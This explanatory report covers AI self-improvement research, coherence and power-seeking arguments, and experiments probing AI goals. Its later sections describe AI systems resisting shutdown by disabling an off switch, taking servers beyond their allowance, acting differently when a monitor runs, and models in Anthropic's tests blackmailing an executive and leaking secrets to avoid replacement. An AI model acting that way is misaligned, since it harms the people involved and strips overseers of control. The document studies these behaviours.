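METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them, not how long the system can keep going. GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, GPT-5's was 214 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview's was 16 hours or more. The GPT-5 figure dates from January 2026, before METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

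An AI model might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours, while a script that checks a web server every minute can run for ten years, even though each check would take a person only seconds. A system with a 16-hour time horizon also fails half the tasks of that length, and most owners would want it to be far more reliable before leaving it alone overnight.

The horizons rose from minutes to at least 16 hours while AI models kept their weights fixed during use, so a system can do two working days of difficult work with only what it learned in training and what it can hold in its context or notes. But Patel's claim is about longer periods. He asked whether an AI video editor would understand a channel after six months as well as a human editor would, and a test made of separate tasks doesn't measure that, however long each task is.

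## Self-modification or automated research and development?

A system that updates its own weights during use may get better at its job without getting better at improving itself. Recursive improvement needs both, because the gains from one round have to help produce the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this feedback as the defining feature of recursive improvement and points out that it doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. An organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can have the same feedback.

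AI could improve AI in two ways. A system could rewrite its own code or weights, or AI systems could do more and more of the work of building their successors, while each working system stays as it was on release. Good's machine that designs better machines could do either, but some later writers had self-rewriting in mind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea through Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of 2001, which improves its own capacity to improve, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial.

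### Drexler's shorter route

Drexler argued that automating AI research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. The research consists of tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. These tasks are loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. Developers can automate them one at a time, in whatever order is easiest, and each task they automate speeds up work on the rest.

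This is part of why Drexler thought self-transforming agents would be harder to build than services and would add little. Their builders would have to automate the same tasks, and any mechanism for self-improvement would speed up ordinary development before it produced such an agent.

He saw no obvious limit to the pace of automated development, and he thought that waiting for self-improving agents to appear had made people complacent. He expected this development to be controllable because its fastest part would produce only building blocks, such as better algorithms, while the applications that act in the world would stay outside that part.

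This is a good argument against putting a whole research laboratory inside one agent. It applies less to more modest kinds of self-rewriting, because a harness can be a very short program and coding agents can already edit programs.

### A coding agent that edits its own harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered it impossible in practice to prove beforehand that a change will help, as Schmidhuber's design required. For example, even a new tool for running tests might confuse an agent. The system in their paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead makes a change and then tests whether it helped.

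It starts with one coding agent, made of an AI model with fixed weights and a simple Python harness. The harness has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each iteration then goes through the same steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
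2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature. The program hands this proposal back to it as a programming task.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a test built from problems in Python projects, the best candidates then attempt another 140.
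5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping poor performers in the archive was useful. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

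After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On the full version of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. For example, the agent learned to view particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have an AI model choose the best one.

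In another comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes. The agents it produced improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off. This is some evidence of recursive improvement, since the modified agents seem to have been better than the original at making modifications. The evidence covers only coding, where the skill being tested is also the skill needed to edit a harness.

The weights, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never changed. When the researchers put the best SWE-bench harness around a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original harness. The improvement was in the harness, and it carried over to a model not used in the search. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes and OpenAI's o3-mini took the tests, so it is hard to say which one improved itself.

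### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test results into instructions about what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable. They reasoned that an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing itself, so for tasks other than coding, the improvement procedure needs to improve separately. A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both.

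On the full Polyglot test, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The new system did much better on other tasks. Its score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a system that people had designed for this task. The starting score of 0% exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format.

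The hyperagents also added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Such improvements also helped in a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improvement procedure achieved almost nothing there in 50 iterations, while procedures that had developed on paper review and robotics produced substantially better graders. However, the AI model's weights and the tests were again fixed, and people still wrote the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

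### Google's AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, improves programs that people give it. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes to existing versions. The evaluator runs and ranks the results, and only the best correct programs go into a database for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

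Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the systems that train its own AI models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, and that it sped up another routine, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5%. Google Cloud credits AlphaEvolve with a better way of scheduling jobs, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

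These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they would contribute little to an intelligence explosion. Making the matrix routine 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the routine took up about 5% of the training time, the most that any faster version could have saved. AlphaEvolve would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since work that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

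### What each system changes

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) compares several self-improving agents by what they edit. One of them, Gödel Agent, patches its own code while running. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, rewrites its own tools in the middle of a job. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less clearly a case of self-modification, because the parent agent stays in the archive unchanged and the edited version is a new agent.

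| System | What changes | What people keep fixed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, from the previous section | Weights | The training method and the questions that score it | Self-rewriting |
| Gödel Agent, Live-SWE-Agent | The running harness | The AI model | Self-rewriting |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness of a new agent | The weights, tests, archive rules and improvement procedure | Between the two |
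| Hyperagents | The harness of a new agent, including its improvement procedure | The weights, the tests and, in most experiments, the choice of parents | Between the two |
| AlphaEvolve | Training code and other software | The task and the evaluator | Automated development |
| Coding agents inside AI companies | A successor, through its training code and experiments | Research priorities | Automated development |

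None of these systems rewrites its weights, harness and training code together. Zhang and Hu's team imagined agents that would rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for later because of the cost. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks even without any training.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies are automating more of their own research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted.

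OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

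These figures all come from the companies themselves and mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. An engineer who lets Claude write every line of code may still spend most of the day deciding what to build and waiting for experiments. Productivity estimates measure the speedup more directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, but they consider this very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

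Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, a more cautious assessment than the figure of 80% might suggest. AI could still be producing a smaller acceleration, and that acceleration could be growing.

### When improvement feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in outside inputs, such as researchers and computers. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

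They consider a loop with three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI. More capable AI then adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In simplified form, progress accelerates by itself if

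(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

The researchers put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.65 points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, each point would have to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

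To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is too low.

For example, a 10% gain in efficiency adds 0.65 points of capability, which increases research effort by about 6% and eventually leads to another 6% gain in efficiency. The next gains are about 3.4% and 2%, and the feedback fades out after bringing the total to about 24%. If each point of capability instead increased research effort by 20%, the gains would grow from 10% to 13%, then to nearly 17%, and so on.

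The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2, enough for acceleration. But if the staff's true productivity gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the product would fall back to about 0.6. The researchers call the calculation very rough, and they expect the effect of capability on research effort to be rising.

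Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products, so a large staff of AI researchers might spend much of its time waiting for chips. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A routine that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can only get twice as fast, which limits how far the kind of work AlphaEvolve did for Gemini can go. Progress might speed up only temporarily, or it might be rapid on tasks that a program can score and much slower elsewhere.

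The condition doesn't depend on whether one system rewrites itself. Drexler was therefore right that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a self-modifying agent, but for the same reason, avoiding such agents wouldn't prevent an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that automated research might discover algorithms that let AI systems update their weights efficiently during use. Developing AI as services could then produce the kind of individual learner that the agent view expects.

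### When copies do all the research

Suppose that copies of Claude write the training code for the next Claude, generate its training data, grade its answers and review its safety tests. Drexler would call this a development process, but one could also say that Claude is modifying itself. He observed that the choice of words depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

Automated research and development would still differ in practice from a system that rewrites itself as it runs. The old version stays unchanged, so people can compare the new one with it and go back if something is wrong. They can also give some of the roles to a different AI model or keep the final tests for themselves. But these protections depend on how people organise the work, and each one takes time, so a company in a hurry may not want to use them.

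Copies that share a blind spot are likely to miss the same faults in their successor, and the successor may inherit the blind spot from the data they wrote. Zhang and Hu's team similarly warned that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the system worse in that respect with each generation. If the copies also shared a lasting goal, the development process would closely resemble the self-improving agent that Omohundro described.

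### Would a system care about its successor?

An AI system with such a goal would probably want some changes to its successor and resist others. If Omohundro's chess robot only wanted games to be won, it would welcome a successor that played better chess but have reason to oppose one that cared about something else. Automated development doesn't remove this motive, and it gives the system opportunities to act on it, for example when the system selects training data. A system whose only goal is to finish its current assignment has no reason to influence its successor.

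The experiments with self-editing agents provide little evidence about how AI systems would treat their successors. Zhang and Hu's team found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour, but their agents changed only the harness and could not alter the AI model's weights or the rules for selecting agents. The message board incident of July 2026 is slightly more relevant, because some agents left scripts to help others after they themselves had stopped. However, those others were running at the same time on the same test, and most were copies of the same model. A more direct experiment would have an AI model prepare training data for one successor that shared its goals and another that did not, then check whether it did the job worse for the second or slanted that successor's data towards its own goals.

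## When does an intelligent system need goals about the world?

Some defenders of the agent view doubt that a highly capable system would care only about finishing its current task, partly because of the coherence argument, which is mathematical. According to this argument, a system with inconsistent preferences can be led to give up things it values and get nothing in return, so capable systems should come to act as though they were maximising a single measure of how good things are.

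### Paying to go in a circle

Such a loss could happen with the three planning systems that vote on designs for a lunar lander. Majorities of them prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the space agency follows these votes and will pay £1 million each time to change to a design it prefers. It starts with A. A contractor offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, and the agency accepts each offer. In this situation, which philosophers call a money pump, the agency has paid £3 million to return to its original design and would accept the same three offers again.

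The agency's preferences violate one of four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for choices between uncertain prospects:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
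- Independence: adding the same chance of a third prospect to both options doesn't change which one it prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. We can assign a number *u* to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the highest value of

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome) × *u*(outcome).

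If full success has a utility of 10, partial success 6 and failure 0, an even chance of full success or failure has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed partial success.

There are money pumps for the other axioms too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits the most extensive set to Gustafsson, who argues for completeness first and then uses it to support the other three. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. A system much smarter than people should notice any loss that people could notice, and fix its cause. Competition could have the same effect on systems that can't fix themselves, because wasteful systems lose out to more efficient ones.

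### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah, who expected services to come before integrated systems, replied that coherence alone tells us nothing about what a system will do. Take any system and consider every possible history, meaning a complete sequence of what the system observes and does. Then define

*u*(history) = 1 if the system's own policy produces that history, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the system does, it maximises this function perfectly. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches, which we can imagine as motors connected to a random number generator. If the robot breaks down, we can say that it most preferred the history in which it broke down at that moment. Nobody can exploit it, because it has nothing it would trade. Even the space agency maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to paying £3 million and ending up with design A.

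The theorem becomes more informative if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a given time. The agency's trades then look wasteful, because it ends up with the same design and less money. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about snapshots. People also care whether someone earned their money or stole it.

The services view depends on goals that are partly about how the system achieves a result. A translation system's goal might be to translate one document within an hour, using only the computer it was given, and then stop. This goal ranks histories by what the system does during that hour, and it can satisfy all four axioms. A perfectly coherent system can therefore have either a task-directed or a world-directed goal.

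Shah thought the theorem's real use was to describe choices compactly. With 1,000 outcomes, there are 499,500 pairs to choose between and infinitely many gambles. A utility function describes all of these choices with 1,000 numbers. But those numbers can be anything, and whether the system is dangerous depends on which outcomes have the highest numbers.

### Would an AI system avoid exploitation?

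Writers on AI safety had often claimed that theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy beats. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result derives a utility function from the axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Showing that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited requires a separate argument for each axiom.

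That argument is weakest for completeness. Suppose a system has no preference between a fast lander and a safe one, and still has none when the fast one is discounted by £1 million, so it doesn't consider them equally good either. It might swap the discounted fast lander for the safe one, then swap the safe one for the fast lander at full price, and so lose £1 million. But it could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) developed a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. *Absolutist AI* (2023) concedes that such agents *may* pursue dominated strategies, but says no one can show they must.

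Some of Thornley's critics thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly. They accepted looser results of the form "if an agent avoids this kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can describe it as coherent in that way". The looser definition keeps the theorems but makes them less useful for prediction, because someone still has to show that AI systems will avoid the behaviour.

Adam Bales, another philosopher, doubted that they always would. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* summarises his argument as being that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. Suppose a purchasing system would need £10,000 of computing to find and remove every cycle in its preferences. If there is a 1% chance that a trader will find one and make £3,000 from it, the expected loss is only £30, so the system does better to stay slightly inconsistent.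 *Math for AI safety* also warns that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans to compare.

Bales's point is strongest for small inconsistencies that nobody is looking for. A system that competes for years against capable rivals has more to lose from its inconsistencies, and so more reason to remove them. But Shah's construction shows that removing them wouldn't give the system a goal about the world.

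### A pressure instead of a proof

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepted that coherence doesn't logically require goals, but argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that it still pushes systems towards them. One version of this idea, from the discussion of Shah's argument, imagines a system that sometimes steers towards an outcome and otherwise acts from habit. The part that steers has a reason to remove habits that get in its way, but the habits give the system no reason to stop steering. Shah thought this seemed right, though he was wary of talking about "parts" of an AI. The argument also assumes that the system is already steering towards something.

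*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also grants that Shah's logic is sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals, which simplicity might provide. A system that has received 100 yes-or-no signals could have received any of about 10³⁰ sequences. No computer can store a separate action for each, so the system's behaviour must follow from something much shorter than a full list. A goal is short, and Shah agreed that a system with an explicit, simple utility function would probably be goal-directed. But an instruction such as "translate this document and stop" is also short, so a system can have a simple rule for its behaviour without having a goal about the wider world.

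The most persuasive reply is that training would remove a preference for going in pointless circles, even though a utility function over histories could describe that preference. If developers score a system on its results, going in circles wastes time and lowers the score. For a similar reason, animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Someone else in the same discussion answered that this argument has two steps, first that the system cares about outcomes, and second that a capable system that cares about outcomes will seek power. Coherence bears only on the second step. Whether the system cares about outcomes depends on how people train it.

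Shah had never denied that people might build goal-directed systems. He later said he had come to expect them more, because reinforcement learning with large neural networks now seemed more likely to lead to general intelligence. Developers increasingly train AI models on the results they achieve, so the first step is plausible for future systems.

But training on results favours only goals that affect the score. Suppose a coding system is scored on whether its program works at the end of a two-hour task. Wasting the first hour lowers the score, but whether the system would still care about the program in the third hour has no effect, because scoring has ended. Such training should therefore make systems more coherent within a task without selecting directly for goals that outlast it. It could still produce such goals by accident, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

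### When extra resources are worth taking

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, his version of Omohundro's drives, contains two claims (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). The first is that survival, resources and similar means would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these means.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both argue that just because something would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't mean the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict what an agent will pursue, we need to know the risks, the alternatives and what the agent would have to give up.

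Suppose the coding system is moving the online shop to its new payment provider. In simplified form, taking over extra servers is worthwhile for the system if

(rise in the probability of success) × (value of success) > (cost, as the system's goal counts it).

If success is worth 10 and the extra servers raise its probability from 0.95 to 0.96, taking them adds 0.1 in expected value. The system does better to leave the servers alone if its goal includes a penalty of 0.5 for taking them, but it should take them if there is no penalty.

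A deadline doesn't change this. If the move has to be finished by five o'clock, the extra servers are still worth 0.1 at four, and a system that ignores costs still has a reason to take them. To be usefully bounded, the goal has to include costs as well as a deadline.

A goal also has to penalise the right things. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to develop new technology or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. But if a neighbour's car would get it to the shop sooner, it has a reason to take the car, because its goal penalises delay but not theft.

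A single bounded task at least limits how much a system could gain from more resources. The probability of success can't exceed 1, so a system already at 0.95 can add at most 0.05, which is worth 0.5 if success is worth 10. Any cost above 0.5 would therefore deter the system even from a step that guaranteed success. But the cost needed to deter it rises with the value of success. If success were worth 1,000, extra servers that raised the probability by 0.01 would be worth 10, and a cost of 0.5 would no longer deter the system.

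An open-ended goal has no such limit. Suppose a system's goal gives it 10 for every day it runs a business, over 1,000 days. Without interruptions, the total is 10,000. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone shuts the system down for good, the expected total is

10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹) ≈ 1,000.

Removing the risk of shutdown is therefore worth about 9,000 to the system, or 18,000 times the cost that was enough to protect the servers. Even halving the daily risk would be worth nearly 1,000. But for a one-day task worth 10, a 1% chance of shutdown lowers the expected value by only 0.1.

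The owner could get the same 1,000 days of work from 1,000 one-day assignments, none of which would give the system much reason to resist shutdown. This works only if the system's goal in each assignment is limited to that day. If its goal in every assignment is for the business to prosper for all 1,000 days, dividing the work doesn't reduce its reason to resist shutdown.

A system therefore has a strong reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown only if it has a goal that the extra resources or time would help it achieve, and if the benefit outweighs any losses, as measured by that goal. It must also have information about the opportunity and be able to act on it, which is why chess programs don't resist being switched off.

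### Most goals favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues tried to show mathematically how common such reasons are. They modelled an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They then asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

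The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, including shutdown, and stay there for good. The agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so it heads for the state with the highest reward. If we assign four different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in the rest. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, avoiding it is optimal in 99% of cases.

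One of their examples is Pac-Man, with its normal scoring replaced by arbitrary rewards. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals, which for a state *s* is

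POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, *V** is the most total reward the agent can collect from there, and the average is over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. More power isn't always better. In one example, a direct route can reach two final states, and a longer one can reach those two and a third. The longer route offers more power, but the direct one is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the third state is the best only one time in three.

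The shutdown result applies to agents that care as much about the distant future as about the present, like the system with an open-ended goal in the example above. An agent that cares only about its next step has no general reason to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any degree of concern about the future, but it requires stricter symmetries in the environment.

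Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that policies are optimal and that agents can fully observe their environment, whereas real AI systems learn imperfect policies and see only part of the world. The researchers expect the main conclusions to carry over, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. It matters more for the services view that "most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging a set of rewards among the states, with each arrangement counted equally. Developers don't weigh all goals equally but try to pick good ones, though Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

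### Random desires about whole worlds

Gallow asked a similar question and got a much weaker result. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out has its own degree of desirability for her, independent of the others. Her own choices are part of how the world turns out, so she might prefer not to interrupt her work even if an interruption would bring her more resources.

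For any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three actions available, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each. But Gallow found three biases. If her desires follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, and she favours choices that lead to more choices later.

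For example, suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires so that she will take the first one. She gets the better of two possible worlds if she keeps them, and a third possible world if she changes them. Since each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

A preference for later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow concluded that these biases only weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. A reader objected that Gallow's models don't include actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources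 for later use.

| | Turner and colleagues | Gallow |
|---|---|---|
| What goals are about | Individual states of the environment | Complete ways the world could turn out, including the agent's own choices |
| Which goals count | Every rearrangement of a set of rewards, counted equally | Random desires, independent for each possible world |
| What the agent is like | Optimal, with full sight of a finite environment | Perfectly rational, but possibly uncertain about results |
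| Result | Most goals favour avoiding shutdown if the distant future matters as much as the present | Biases towards predictable results, unchanged desires and later choices, but not towards survival or resources in general |

Much of the difference comes from what goals can be about. If goals concern only where an agent ends up, having more options usually helps the agent. If they can also concern how it gets there, as in Shah's histories, nearly any action could be what the agent wants. Real goals probably fall in between, since a system trained to fix software would care about some results and some ways of reaching them, and neither would be random.

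Philosophers also disagree about particular means. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, whereas *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the reply that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as states seek power without wiping out every rival. As in the earlier example, drawbacks that matter under the system's goal can outweigh a real gain.

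### Can training teach a system to count costs?

Whether a coding system assigns a penalty of 0.5 or zero to taking servers depends on its training, which neither theorem covers. *Absolutist AI* describes one way to train in such a penalty, in which developers could penalise a system for taking too great a risk of killing someone, however good the result would otherwise be. The system should then learn that killing never increases its reward. The paper argues that coherence arguments don't show that such a constraint would break down, because they assume that rewards depend only on outcomes.

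The same method could teach the coding system to leave other people's servers alone. But training can only penalise what happens during training. If no training task gives the system a chance to take extra servers, it is never penalised for doing so, and it may take them when it first gets the chance. Developers would have to build such chances into the training tasks, and they can't foresee every kind.

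A penalty can also train the system to pursue the wrong goal, because two different goals can earn the same score, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out about human ratings. For example, if a monitor records every server the system uses during training, the system might learn to weigh the penalty for taking a server only when the monitor is running.

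## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems' goals

To find out which goals AI models have, researchers put them in situations, such as a planned shutdown, where different goals would lead to different behaviour. Some models have responded with sabotage or blackmail. Establishing that they did this is much easier than explaining why.

### Three explanations

Suppose the coding system is halfway through moving the online shop to its new payment provider when it reads that the owner will shut it down at noon, and it disables the off switch. It might have a lasting goal, such as staying in operation, that came from training and not from any user. It might be pursuing its assigned task to excess, treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the move. Or it might be imitating a character, since language models learn from many stories about machines that fight to survive. Drexler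 saw imitation as the main complication for his claim that AI systems don't want anything by default.

These explanations predict different things when the situation changes.

| Change | Lasting goal of its own | Excessive pursuit of the task | Imitation of a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if the scene still resembles the story |
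| The owner assigns the opposite task | The system's aim stays the same | The system's aim reverses | The aim changes if the new role suggests another character |
| The owner says clearly that shutdown comes first | Resistance continues, at least when the system expects to succeed | Resistance mostly stops | Resistance falls if the wording suggests an obedient character |
| The dramatic details go but the stakes remain | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance falls |

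A single act by an AI system could have several causes, and imitation is especially hard to rule out because nearly any behaviour resembles that of some character. Compliance is weaker evidence about a system's goals than resistance, because a system with a lasting goal might comply whenever it suspects a test.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments on 16 AI models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an assistant that could read and send a fictional company's email. Alex learned from the emails that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that day. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was about to abandon. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop Kyle. For example, the people who could overrule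 him were out of reach.

They then separated the two possible motives. One version kept the planned replacement but gave Alex no goal, and the emails said the new system had the same priorities. Another version kept the conflict over goals but guaranteed that Alex would stay in place. In that version, they tested whether Alex would leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal. The table shows how often five of the models did harm, out of 100 runs in each version.

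| Model | Blackmail, with both motives | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. The harmful behaviour was therefore not just random error.

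GPT-4.1 fits the second explanation well. It nearly always caused harm when it had an assigned goal, even if its own position was safe, and never did when it had none. Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way, because it usually resorted to blackmail even without an assigned goal to protect. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others that losing them would hurt the company or that Kyle couldn't be trusted. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

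The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in four opposing pairs. It leaked documents under all eight, at rates from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. The rates for serving American interests and for sharing benefits globally were almost the same, at 57% and 60%. A fixed preference for one side doesn't explain these similar rates, but the low rate for ethical principles shows that the content of the goal still mattered.

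None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that the models were imitating stories. Anthropic acknowledged that presenting the affair and the shutdown together may have encouraged the models to use every detail they were given. The versions with neither a threat nor a conflict kept the affair and produced no blackmail, but they were also much less like a blackmail story.

One result counts against the idea that the models were knowingly acting out a fiction. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour, and a model continuing a story might well write that the story is real.

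Forbidding the behaviour only partly prevented it. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. A similar ban on disclosing confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%. Ignorance of what the company wanted therefore does not fully explain the behaviour.

### Shutdown during a maths test

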